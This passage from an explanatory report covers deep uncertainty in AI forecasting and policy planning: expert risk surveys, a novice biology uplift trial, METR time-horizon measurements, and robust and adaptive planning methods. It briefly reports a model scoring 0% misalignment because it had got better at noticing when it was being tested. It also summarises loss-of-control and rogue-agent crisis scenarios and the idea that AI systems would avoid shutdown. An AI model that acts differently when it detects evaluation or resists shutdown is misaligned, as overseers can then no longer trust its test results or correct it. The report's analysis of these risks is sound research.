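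Some individuals give higher estimates, and others give lower ones. The two figures from 2023 are also inconsistent. Extinction caused by losing control of AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI advances, so it can't be more probable than the broader event, yet its median estimate was twice as high. An earlier section covers the dispute over whether such numbers deserve any weight in policy.

They are an even poorer guide to alignment difficulty, because an estimate of catastrophe combines the answers to several questions. Suppose one expert gives a 90% chance that somebody will build superhuman AI this century, a 20% chance that its alignment will then fail, and a 50% chance that the failure will be catastrophic. Another expert's answers to the same questions are 10%, 90% and 100%. Both estimate a 9% chance of catastrophe, although they disagree widely about how likely alignment is to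 fail.

Grace and colleagues described the alignment problem to some of their respondents, and 57% called it harder or much harder than other problems in AI. But respondents could have given that answer whether they thought the problem needed a few more years of work or that nobody could solve it.

Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found that they fell into two clusters, those who saw AI as a tool that people can control and those who saw it as an agent that people may be unable to control. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all find it useful to gain resources and avoid being shut down. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such concepts.

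Unfamiliarity may make people complacent, but people who find the danger implausible also have little reason to read about it. The adversarial collaboration supports the second explanation, since its sceptics spent weeks on the arguments and hardly changed their minds.

Views on separate questions also tend to be correlated. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* observes that people who expect alignment to need very elaborate methods usually also think an aligned AI would have to take drastic action to make the world safe, such as building self-replicating nanotechnology. People who expect simpler methods to work tend to think better cyber defence and automated safety research would help a lot. This correlation is partly reasonable, because anyone who fears that other developers will release misaligned systems needs a stronger defence against them. But one assumption about alignment can then push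 every part of a person's forecast in the same direction.

### Three questions with different levels of uncertainty

Part of the confusion comes from treating alignment difficulty as a single question. Uncertainty about how often a current model misbehaves on a given test is mostly statistical. If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent runs, a tester can be about 95% confident that it would misbehave in fewer than 0.3% of further runs. That still allows for up to 3,000 failures if the situation arises a million times, but more testing will narrow the range.

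A model's score on a misalignment test applies to real use only if the model behaves the same way in both. The speaker in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on research into the workings of AI models, recalls that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misalignment on Anthropic's tests because it had become much better at noticing when it was being tested.

Tests can also make failures look more common than they are. A commenter on *Apollo Research did not find any instances of egregious misalignment* notes that researchers often produce failures with deliberately skewed training data, or in long conversations with extremely distressed users, and that nobody knows how often such conditions arise naturally. To estimate the number of failures in real use, planners need to know how often these conditions occur as well as how often models fail under them.

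Whether present methods will work on far more capable systems is a case of scenario uncertainty. Up to about level 7, researchers can describe what success and failure would look like and have some evidence on each, but the odds depend on whether results carry over to systems that don't exist. Levels 8 and 9 are closer to recognised ignorance. One needs a theory that nobody has, and the other needs a kind of AI that nobody has described, so there is little basis for saying how long either would take or what it would involve.

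The question of what counts as aligned is partly a dispute about values, which more testing can't resolve. A system that reliably does what its developers intend is aligned in the sense used here, but its customers or a neighbouring country may dislike those intentions. Hou and Green (2023), in *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem*, separate the values of individuals, organisations, nations and the world, and note that values at each level affect the others. A model that helps a ministry to censor the press might satisfy the organisation that runs it and fail by the standards of every other level. This disagreement is ambiguity in Stirling's sense, and is enough to make the uncertainty deep under the usual definition.

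People also disagree about how reliable an alignment method must be. Martin describes two standards. Under the stricter one, the method must keep working however intelligent AI becomes. Under the other, it only has to safely align systems strong enough to reduce the danger from other AI systems, for example by doing alignment research or improving cyber defence. Two researchers with the same forecast could therefore call the problem unsolved or nearly solved, depending on which standard they apply. Before asking experts how hard alignment is, a government should specify which systems it means, whose intentions those systems should follow and how often they may fail.

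## How do AI questions move from one level to another?

The level of a question can change as people learn more about it. Courtney and colleagues expected it to fall, writing that truly ambiguous situations "tend to migrate toward one of the other levels over time". Their first example was entering the Russian market, which for most industries had moved from Courtney's level 4 in 1992 to level 3 by 1997 because politics and regulation had become more stable. Their second example, consumer multimedia, was still at level 4, but they expected it to reach level 3 or 2 within several years.

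Walker and colleagues warned that research can also expose unsuspected complications, which would raise the level. This is compatible with the other claim, which is about what usually happens rather than what can happen. But neither group counted cases. In the Russian example, companies that had just learned to plan for a range of futures had to start again in August 1998, nine months after the article appeared, when Russia defaulted on its domestic debt and devalued the rouble.

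### Two rival models

Suppose a government wants to know whether AI will automate AI research by the end of 2029. Under a feedback model, in which AI research speeds itself up, the chance is 80%. Under a bottleneck model, in which experiments hold it back, the chance is 20%. The government thinks the two models are equally likely to be right, so its overall estimate is 50%.

A year of data then arrives. The feedback model had given such data a 60% chance and the bottleneck model only 10%. Bayes' rule multiplies each model's weight by the chance it gave to what happened, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 100%:

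feedback model: (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.30 / 0.35 = 86%

The government can check whether the question has changed level by seeing how much the answer still depends on the weights people started with. The table shows the chance of automated research for three starting weights.

| Starting weight on the feedback model | Before any data | After one such result | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
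| 25% | 35% | 60% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% | 71% | 78% |
| 75% | 65% | 77% | 79% |

People who began 30 percentage points apart are about four points apart after two results, if the results are independent. The uncertainty is now nearly statistical, and the government could use a figure of about 78% in an expected-value calculation.

Suppose instead that the second year brings a result that was very unlikely under both models, with a probability of 1% under the feedback model and 0.5% under the bottleneck model. Bayes' rule now raises the weight on the feedback model from 86% to 92%, because the result was twice as probable under that model. Both models have failed, but anyone who looked only at the weights would think the question was nearly settled.

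The government could have guarded against this by keeping 5% of its probability for "neither model is right". If it guessed that an unknown third model would have given the surprising result a 20% chance, the probability of "neither" would rise from 5% to 53%. Planners would then know that both models may be wrong, but the question would have moved back up, since nobody can calculate a date from "neither". Even the 53% isn't reliable, because it would be 22% if the guess had been 5%.

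The model behind the AI Futures Project's dates failed in a similar way in November 2026, as described earlier.

### Why a year of data can widen a forecast

A forecast can also widen without a great surprise in the data. When a reader asked whether another year of data should narrow its forecast for automated coding, the AI Futures Project replied that it should on average, but that the uncertainty "could easily go up". The forecasters would probably become slightly more confident if progress kept pace or sped up, but they might become less confident if it slowed. This is because computing power and the research workforce grow more slowly in the later period, which spreads the probability over more years.

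An invented forecast shows how both halves of the reply can be true. A forecaster gives a 90% chance that a milestone will arrive in 2027–2029 and a 10% chance that it will arrive in 2030–2059, with the probability spread evenly within each period. The 80% interval is about 2.7 years wide. If the milestone hasn't arrived by the end of 2029, only the later period remains, and the new interval is 24 years wide. But there is a 90% chance that it will have arrived by then, leaving no uncertainty, so the expected width at the end of 2029 is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 24 = 2.4 years, slightly less than at the start.

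So Courtney and colleagues' claim holds on average when at least one of the forecaster's models is roughly right. It is much less reassuring for a planner who is already in the one case out of ten, or whose models are all wrong.

### A trial of AI in the laboratory

The question of whether chatbots would help amateurs make dangerous viruses moved to a lower level of uncertainty in 2026. Some researchers feared they would, because chatbots were scoring better than experts on written tests of practical biology. Others replied that laboratory work depends on manual and visual skills that nobody learns from text. There was little evidence either way, because the few public studies in real laboratories had at most ten participants or were short.

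Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran a much larger one, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, but only one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

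Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant, and it got further through the steps of most tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, in an analysis they had not planned, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

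Participants with AI came to think it less helpful as the weeks passed, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube above any single AI model.

Experts and superforecasters clearly overestimated how many novices would succeed in the trial. They predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks, which would have meant about 21 people in the AI group instead of four. But their forecasts also implied that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25 (27 / 12), and that is still inside the interval. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. The result makes a very large effect unlikely, but AI could still help a lot or not at all.

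Hong and colleagues also made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one project.

Part of the earlier dispute came from asking two questions at once. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on biology problems solved at a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). People who expected AI to help a lot and people who expected it to be little use in a laboratory could both claim support from the data. Separating the two questions made each easier to answer.

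The effect of mid-2025 models on novices in a laboratory is now a matter of statistical uncertainty, with a wide interval that a larger trial could narrow. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that the advice was often wrong, so a lack of practical skill was not the only obstacle. The models of 2026 give more accurate advice, so the 2025 result probably understates their effect, by an amount nobody has measured. For current models, the question has therefore moved partway back up the levels of uncertainty.

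### When the tests run out

The opposite has happened to some measurements of AI capability. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues at METR reported that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Once models pass nearly all of a test, it no longer shows which of them are more capable.

In January 2026, METR added longer tasks to its collection. For Claude Opus 4.5, this cut the top of the 95% interval from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). About three weeks later, in February, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6, and the interval was wide again. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the result as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the recent pace, AI takes more than a year to progress from the bottom of that interval to the top. By May, METR had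 added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The answer had come to depend on choices the data couldn't settle, which mattered more than the width of the interval. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), equally reasonable curves lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 35%. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to just over seven. Most of these results still fell inside the very wide interval, and the choice of tasks mattered more than the choice of curve. These choices affected the doubling time much less, but ErnestScribbler points out an error that could affect it. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, their times would make those tasks look shorter than they are, and nobody outside METR has the data to check.

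METR can write harder tasks, as it did before reporting a figure of 27 hours in November, but each extension takes more time and money. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two skilled people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours of work and could easily cost more than $1 million. Doubling the length of the tasks would double the hours.

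Cotra suggests that the length of a task may stop being a good measure of its difficulty. A one-hour task, such as finding a single fault in a program, is hard to divide among several people, but a month-long project is often a set of shorter jobs that a team can do at the same time. If AI systems can divide such projects among themselves, an AI that can do 80-hour tasks might be able to complete projects of any size, and a six-month horizon would mean little more than a two-week one. Cotra expects this to work only in part. Until it is clear how well it works, analysts are unsure which quantity to measure as well as what its value is.

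The change of tasks also makes forecasts harder to score. By March, Cotra thought her January median of 24 hours was much too low. She guessed that the true figure at the end of 2026 would be over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. METR's 27 hours can't show which forecast was closer, because it comes from a different set of tasks.

### Climate sensitivity from 1979 to 2021

Climate science has a longer record of a question changing level. The question is climate sensitivity, which is how much the world would eventually warm if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled. In 1979, a panel chaired by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated it for the US National Academy of Sciences. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has updated the estimate in each of its main reports.

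| Year | Range | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 1.5–4.5 °C | 3 °C |
| 1990 | 1.5–4.5 °C | 2.5 °C |
| 1995 and 2001 | 1.5–4.5 °C | 2.5 °C in 1995 |
| 2007 | 2–4.5 °C | 3 °C |
| 2013 | 1.5–4.5 °C | None |
| 2021 | 2.5–4 °C | 3 °C |

The range was the same in 2013 as in 1979, despite 34 years of research and an enormous increase in computing power. It had narrowed in 2007, but widened again when studies of recent warming suggested lower values than the models did. The IPCC gave no best estimate in 2013, because different kinds of evidence supported different values.

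Research can strengthen the reasons to trust a range without narrowing it, as it did here. Charney's panel had little basis for attaching a probability to its range, but the later reports call theirs "likely", which in the IPCC's vocabulary means a chance of at least 66%.

The range narrowed in 2021 because researchers combined several kinds of evidence that could check one another: the physics of clouds, the warming since the nineteenth century, and the climates of the distant past. Suppose each had a one in four chance of suggesting a moderate sensitivity even if the true value were very high. If their errors were independent, all three would mislead only one time in 64. More detailed models didn't produce the narrowing. As Walker and colleagues had warned, their spread was wider than the previous generation's. The models available for the 2021 report ran from about 1.8 to 5.6 °C, largely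 because they treated clouds differently.

AI researchers can copy this approach, but their methods have to be independent. Several forecasts that all extrapolate METR's time horizons provide little more evidence than one. Old evidence also remained useful to climate scientists because the quantity they studied in 2021 was essentially the same as in 1979, an advantage AI researchers lack.

### What decides the direction

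A question tends to move to a lower level when researchers can measure the answer and agree on the measure. The laboratory trial had a clear criterion for each task. By contrast, METR has begun to test AI on work that requires judgement, such as scoring philosophical arguments, where models did worse than people, according to Newsroom America. No computer can mark such work automatically, so results will come more slowly and be easier to dispute. A question's level also depends on who has access to the evidence. Anthropic removed much of METR's evidence on the speed-up of Anthropic's research because it might help competitors, so the same question can be at a lower level for people inside the company than for everyone else.

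Feedback also has to arrive quickly, which in AI means before the system changes. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, which is fast for a study of this kind. Over those six months, the measured time horizon of the best models rose from about two hours to about 12. A two-year trial would have given a more precise answer, but almost nobody would still have been using the models it tested. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by studying things that change more slowly, such as which steps of a task beginners fail at, and then checking only those steps with each new model.

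Finally, some questions **are answered only when the event happens**. Whether alignment methods work on far more capable systems may be one of them. Uncertainty may then drop from the scenario level to near certainty in a day, too late for anyone who had to decide beforehand. Small accidents can give earlier evidence if weaker systems fail in the same way as stronger ones.

| Question | Can researchers measure it? | How long do results stay valid? | Likely direction |
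|---|---|---|---|
| Does AI help novices in a laboratory? | Yes, in a few months | Until much better models appear | Down after each trial, then partly back up |
| Does AI research stall without more chips? | Yes, if a company runs the experiments | Possibly for years | Down |
| How much does AI speed up research at the leading companies? | Yes, mainly from inside | A few months | Down for insiders, less for the public |
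| Will alignment methods work on far more capable systems? | Only on weaker systems | Perhaps not beyond the next generation | Unclear until such systems exist |

On this evidence, Courtney and colleagues are right about narrow questions about existing AI systems. Their examples were markets, which become easier to predict partly because companies settle on standards and governments on laws. Similar decisions could make parts of the AI industry more predictable. But they won't help much in answering questions about future systems, because each new generation can make the evidence on the last one obsolete.

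### Is it worth waiting for evidence?

Waiting for evidence is worthwhile if it might change the decision and the expected improvement outweighs the harm from delay. A planner can often estimate both. Suppose a government could spend $100 million on safeguards against the misuse of AI in biology. The safeguards would prevent $300 million of damage if current models greatly help novices, and none otherwise. The government thinks there is a 40% chance that they do. It could also wait for a trial that gives the right answer 80% of the time, whichever answer is right, and adopt the safeguards only if the trial finds that the models greatly help novices.

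True positives would make up 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% of all cases, and false alarms 0.6 × 0.2 = 12%. The government would therefore pay for the safeguards in 44% of cases and benefit from them in 32%.

| Choice | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Never adopt the safeguards | $0 |
| Adopt them now | 0.4 × 300 − 100 = $20 million |
| Wait for the trial | 0.32 × 300 − 0.44 × 100 = $52 million |
| Wait for a perfect answer | 0.4 × (300 − 100) = $80 million |

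The trial is worth $32 million more than acting now. If it costs $5 million to run, the government still gains $27 million. No study of this question could be worth more than $60 million, the difference in value between acting with a perfect answer and acting now.

This assumes that the delay does no harm. If models greatly help novices, some of the damage will happen while the government waits. This loss matters in the 32% of cases where the trial correctly leads to safeguards, so waiting is not worthwhile if the delay costs more than about $84 million in those cases ($27 million / 0.32).

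The trial's results may also be out of date by the time they arrive. If better models have appeared in the meantime and the result is right only 60% of the time, the expected gain from waiting falls to 0.24 × 300 − 0.48 × 100 = $24 million. That is only $4 million more than the gain from acting now, which doesn't cover the cost of the trial. When systems change quickly, a rough study can be worth more than a careful one that takes longer.

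The government doesn't need to trust its figure of 40%. With the 80% trial, a positive result justifies the safeguards only if the starting probability is above 11%, and a negative result rules them out only if it is below 67%. Outside that range, the trial wouldn't change the government's decision. Two ministers whose estimates both fall within the range can disagree about the risk and still agree to pay for the trial. The government could also avoid most of the harm from delay by adopting the cheapest safeguards at once, with a rule for dropping them if the trial finds no effect.

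This calculation is much harder for alignment methods on far more capable systems, because nobody knows how often tests on today's models would give the right answer about those systems. A planner can still ask which result would change the decision and whether it could arrive in time. If no result meets both conditions, the government gains nothing by waiting.

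## Which planning method fits which level?

When planners can't wait for better evidence, the best way to choose a plan depends on how much they can trust the odds. The table matches the main methods to the levels of uncertainty.

| Level | Method | What planners need |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical uncertainty | Expected value | A trustworthy probability for each outcome |
| Scenario uncertainty with a few futures | Scenario planning | A short list that covers most of what could happen |
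| Scenario uncertainty with many futures | Robust decision making or info-gap analysis | A way to work out what each plan yields in each future |
| Scenario uncertainty or recognised ignorance, if the plan can change later | Dynamic adaptive planning | Something to monitor, and the power to change course |

Robust decision making is of limited use under recognised ignorance, because analysts still have to supply the futures against which it tests plans. Planners at that level mostly have to rely on watching for surprises and keeping resources that would help in many kinds of crisis.

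### Three plans and three forecasts

Suppose a government has a fixed budget to prepare for AI that transforms the economy. It can spend the money on a crash programme of safety research and emergency measures, on slowly building institutions such as a trained inspectorate, or on both. The table gives invented payoffs, in points, for three possible arrival dates.

| Plan | AI in 2 years | AI in 10 years | AI in 25 years | Largest regret |
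|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash programme | 60 | 30 | 10 | 70 |
| Institution-building | 0 | 70 | 80 | 60 |
| Split | 40 | 55 | 50 | 30 |

A plan's regret in a given future is the difference between its score and the score of the best plan for that future. If AI takes 25 years, the crash programme scores 10 points and institution-building, the best plan, scores 80, so the crash programme's regret is 70.

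A government that trusts a forecast can ignore regret and calculate expected values. The next table shows the expected values under three forecasts, with the best plan for each in bold.

| Chance of 2, 10 and 25 years | Crash programme | Institution-building | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, 40%, 30% | 33 | **52** | 49 |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 41 | 37 | **46.5** |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | **52** | 15 | 42.5 |

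Each forecast favours a different plan. Three ministers who each hold one of these forecasts could still agree on the split without first settling their disagreement about timelines. By their own forecasts, the first minister would give up 3 points by accepting the split, the second nothing and the third 9.5. The third would lose 37 points under institution-building, and the first would lose 19 under the crash programme. The split is therefore good enough for all three. Ord similarly recommends hedging between early and late dates.

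The choice among forecasts matters more when evidence could move the probabilities far to one side. If the government divides the remaining probability evenly between the two later dates, institution-building is best when the chance of a two-year arrival is below 36%, and the crash programme is best when it is above 62%. Close to those limits, the split does only slightly worse than the best option. At a 5% chance of early arrival, it scores 19 points less than institution-building, so good evidence for such a low figure would be valuable.

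The example also favours the split by assuming that it does better in every future than the average of the other two plans. This is plausible if the first money spent on each kind of preparation does the most good. If the split only matched the average (30, 50 and 45), it could at best tie for the highest expected value, although its largest regret, 35, would still be the smallest of the three. If half a crash programme would finish too late to help, the split might be a poor choice even for a government that wants to hedge.

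### Scenario planning

Scenario planners pick the few uncertainties that matter most, write a handful of contrasting futures, and look for a plan that does acceptably in all of them. The OECD has written such scenarios for AI. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, reports that the OECD's scenarios for 2030 range from a plateau to accelerating progress. The OECD gives them no probabilities and thinks the evidence can't rule any of them out.

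Planners who have no probabilities for the futures still need a rule for choosing a plan, and reasonable rules can favor different plans. In the payoff table, the split has the best worst case, at 40 points, and the smallest maximum regret. But institution-building is the best plan in two of the three futures, and it has the highest average if the futures are weighted equally, at 50 points against 48.3 for the split.

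A worst-case rule suits decisions in which a very bad result would be irreparable. Elsewhere it can be far too cautious, because it leaves out what a plan might gain in better cases. Planners can avoid some of that caution by first setting a minimum result. If the government needs at least 40 points in every future, only the split qualifies. If it needs 50, no plan qualifies, and it has to find a better plan or decide in which future to accept a lower score.

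Scenario writers also tend to stay close to business as usual and leave out abrupt changes, which is a serious weakness when planning for a technology that might change abruptly.

### Robust decision making, step by step

Robust decision making grew out of an argument at RAND in 1982, while a British naval force was sailing to the Falkland Islands. Sceptics challenged RAND's combat modellers to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying their models offered insight rather than predictions, and the sceptics wondered what such insight was worth. Analysts who use robust decision making run a model thousands of times to find out when a plan would fail, without claiming that any single run is a forecast.

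The carbon-tax study by Robalino and Lempert, mentioned earlier, is a good illustration of the steps:

1. **Frame the decision.** Analysts and the people affected list the goals, the possible plans, the uncertainties and how all of these are connected. Besides the tax, the subsidies and the combination of both, Robalino and Lempert tested taking no action. Their model had 30 uncertain inputs, including how quickly firms learn from one another about new technology.
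2. **Run each plan in many futures.** They kept only futures in which the model reproduced the history of economic growth and energy use since 1950, then had a computer search for the most varied set. It produced 1,611 futures, whose emissions in the middle of the century differed by up to a factor of ten.
3. **Find out where each plan fails.** Analysts look for conditions that the bad results have in common. No action and subsidies alone did consistently worse than the other two plans. The tax alone did best when firms adopted new technology easily and climate change did little damage, and the combination did best otherwise.
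4. **Show the trade-off.** A chart showed which of the two remaining plans was better for every combination of two probabilities, the chance of slow adoption and the chance of severe damage. Where the tax alone was better, adding subsidies cost little. Where the combination was better, leaving them out cost a lot.
5. **Improve the plan and try to break it.** Analysts add or change actions and repeat the test. Robalino and Lempert also had a computer search the inputs they had not yet examined for futures that would contradict their conclusion. It found none.

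As in the Boston water study, probabilities come in only near the end. A minister has to judge two of them, just well enough to say which side of a line they fall on. Analysts can still introduce the hidden weighting described earlier if they count the futures in which a plan does well.

### Plans with signposts and triggers

Dynamic adaptive planning is for decisions that people can revise. The planner adopts a first plan and writes down the assumptions that would ruin it if false. The planner then adds actions that make those assumptions less likely to fail or limit the damage if they do. Finally, the planner chooses signposts, measurements or events to watch, and gives each a trigger, the value at which a prepared change of plan takes effect.

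The carbon-tax study included simple versions of these. The tax would rise each year but return to its starting level in a recession, and the subsidy would end once the new technology had clearly succeeded or failed.

Some AI companies already use triggers. Examples in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) include the capability levels at which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have said they will add safeguards. Mengesha objects that each company watches mainly its own models, one hazard at a time, so nobody has prepared for a cyberattack that disables a biology laboratory's safety systems. Kolt and colleagues add that regulators need enough staff and money to act early and expand their response later.

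The hardest part is choosing a trigger that leaves enough time. Suppose a government wants new legal powers in force before AI reaches a time horizon of 2,000 hours, about a working year. If passing the law takes two years and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the horizon will double 6.7 times in those two years, a roughly hundredfold increase. The government would therefore have to start when the horizon reaches about 20 hours. METR's November figure was 27 hours, so this government should already have started.

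It could instead pass a law now that lets ministers activate the powers within six months. Only 1.7 doublings would happen in that time, so the trigger could be set at about 630 hours. Here, preparing the response gains more time than improving the forecast would.

Even then, the signpost has to stay measurable, and METR has already had trouble measuring horizons much shorter than 630 hours. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a project proposal posted on LessWrong, also warns that when everyone has a reason to hide their progress, a signpost may trigger only when it is time to act. An earlier trigger gives more false alarms, and Mengesha expects these to damage the trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax the standard. It therefore makes sense for the first response to be cheap and easy to reverse, such as an inspection.

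Mengesha also cites experiments on climate cooperation where people contribute to a common fund to avoid a disaster. When they don't know where the danger point lies, cooperation collapses, even among people who want it to succeed. An agreed trigger, even a somewhat arbitrary one, might therefore help governments cooperate.

### Info-gap analysis

In info-gap analysis, a planner starts from a best estimate and asks how wrong that estimate could be before a plan stops being good enough. *Info-gap Theory of Decision* calls this the robustness question. The planner doesn't need a probability for each possible error.

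Suppose the government's best estimate is the first forecast above, with chances of 30%, 40% and 30%. The table shows how many percentage points of probability could move from a later future to the two-year one before each plan's expected value falls below each of the government's targets. It assumes the most damaging shift for each plan. The crash programme misses all three targets even if the estimate is right.

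| Result needed | Institution-building tolerates | The split tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| 40 points | 15 percentage points | Any error |
| 45 points | 9 percentage points | 27 percentage points |
| 50 points | 2.5 percentage points | Nothing, as it expects only 49 |

A government that is content with 45 points should choose the split, because it can tolerate three times as much error in the forecast as institution-building can. A government that insists on 50 has to choose institution-building, and a small error in the forecast would be enough to make it fall short.

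Ben-Haim (2012) argues that choices made this way, without probabilities, are sometimes also likely to succeed. This seems right when large errors are less likely than small ones, because the plan that tolerates more error will then usually be more likely to reach the target.

Info-gap analysis is less convincing when the best estimate is little better than a guess. A government that started from the 80% forecast would find that institution-building misses all the targets by a wide margin, and would get quite different advice. Measuring how far reality can differ from an estimate before a plan fails is of little use to planners if the estimate has no good basis. The method therefore suits questions with a reasonable estimate but no trustworthy probability distribution around it.

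### When are these methods worth their cost?

Building a model and running it in thousands of futures takes time and money that many planners don't have. The specialists behind the 2019 scale give three conditions that make the effort more likely to pay:

- **Deep uncertainty about outside forces.** If analysts know the odds well, the ordinary "predict, then act" approach does about as well for less money.
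- **Plenty of freedom in designing the plan.** A government that can only say yes or no to one proposal gains little from finding out how to improve it.
- **A complex system.** If experts can tell from experience what each plan would lead to, scenario planning may be enough.

The choice between the crash programme and institution-building meets only the first condition. It has three options, and a reader can check the whole analysis with a calculator. A national strategy that combines research funding, licensing, chip exports and a possible treaty meets all three conditions, because each part can be adjusted and companies and other countries would respond to it.

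Analysts also need a model that connects policies to results, but the models of AI progress described earlier disagree about basic mechanisms. Robust decision making allows for this by running several models instead of choosing one. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, stresses this use of many models, along with discussion between analysts and the people affected. Running several models helps only if at least one of them is roughly right about what matters.

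### How people have used these methods on AI

RAND has used scenarios most. Its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* has run hundreds of "Day After" games, in which players respond to an imagined AI crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the two-hour format, in which ten to sixteen people play the American president's national security advisers. In the four runs it reports, players first faced a huge cyberattack from an unknown source, then learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it. They recommended incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or AI. Many wanted a faster way to identify the attacker, backup systems for essential services and a response plan written in advance.

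In another scenario, China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year, and an American company then says it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, found over six runs that players who expected the first to reach AGI to gain a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive action. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, report on ten exercises about AI-designed biological threats, with 119 participants.

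These games are a form of scenario planning. They are good for finding out what officials would need to know or have ready in a particular crisis, but they don't score a set of plans across many futures. Smith and colleagues leave judgements about the best policies to later analysis of more runs. The reports call each scenario a "signpost" on the path to transformative AI, but the signpost is the crisis itself, which comes too late to serve as a warning.

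RAND's "Rideout" strategy has the aims of a robust plan. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should try to avoid disaster whatever course AGI takes, and keep its options open, instead of trying to win a race. Frelinger and Mueller recommend making the AI industry more resilient and preparing defences against other countries' AI-enabled weapons. Their argument draws on what stabilised the nuclear rivalry in the Cold War. Their summary doesn't mention testing the strategy against alternatives in simulated futures.

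Another RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), makes a similar case for resilience. It compares four futures with increasing damage from AI accidents, and argues that countries that manage the damage well could overtake those that developed advanced AI first. All four futures assume that AI brings large benefits and vary only the harm, so they can't show how the strategy would compare with others if the benefits were small.

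RAND has also published a mathematical model of the race to AGI that lets policymakers compare strategies. It assumes that the outcome depends on whether rivals choose to accelerate. A robust decision making study would vary that assumption as well.

The closest thing to a full analysis is a pilot from August 2026. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) ask what a government would need to be able to do whichever crisis comes. They drew up 28 scenarios in four groups: loss of control over AI, seizure of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. They varied the scenarios within each group by combining features such as whether anyone intended the harm. They then listed 65 government capabilities and planned to rate each one in every scenario for whether it would be needed, whether a government could improvise it, how well it would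 work and what harm it might do to others.

They rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and they treat the results as illustrations. All but one of the 13 mostly needed advance preparation. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of them at once, so a government with only half of them might have almost no effective response.

Mengesha and colleagues then ranked the capabilities by five rules, such as counting only the worst scenarios or excluding anything that might harm third parties. Getting government institutions to act and working with other countries came near the top under nearly every rule. The researchers suggest that governments could therefore start preparing before agreeing on how much risk to accept. That may be so, but the agreement between rules is weaker than it looks, because four of the five counted a capability whenever it was at least moderately effective.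 The fifth counted only capabilities that would decide the outcome. Under that rule, getting institutions to act qualified in 4% of scenarios, and containing AI systems already in use came first with 32%. The pilot also sets no triggers for when a government should pay for the capabilities it identifies.

Other work has mostly used the methods' vocabulary without applying them. Participants at a January 2026 meeting on AGI discussed "no-regrets" actions for the American government (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), a phrase that also appears among Courtney's moves. Xavier proposes rules that would work whether AI progress slows, continues or accelerates, but acknowledges not having tested them. Mengesha's earlier paper explains robust decision making but doesn't apply it. It recommends a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers and agencies would file their planned responses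 to a shared set of scenarios.

Several online proposals call for the full method. *Rebooting AI Governance* makes the general case, and *Model-Based Policy Analysis under Deep Uncertainty* explains how simulation models could help find robust policies. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* compares ordinary scenario planning to preparing for a board game by memorising the opponent's most likely moves, which is useless once the opponent makes an unexpected move. It recommends instead testing a general strategy in billions of simulated games to find out when it fails. The proposal reports no computational modelling of this kind in AI governance so far.

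| Work | How far it went |
|---|---|
| Day After AGI exercises | Scenario planning through games, without comparing plans across futures |
| Rideout strategy | An argument for a robust plan, drawing on the Cold War |
| Mengesha and colleagues' pilot | A partial robustness analysis that used ratings instead of a model |
| Xavier's rules and Mengesha's registry | Borrowed vocabulary, with no analysis of alternative plans |
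| Online proposals for exploratory modelling | Calls for a full analysis |

### False precision and false depth

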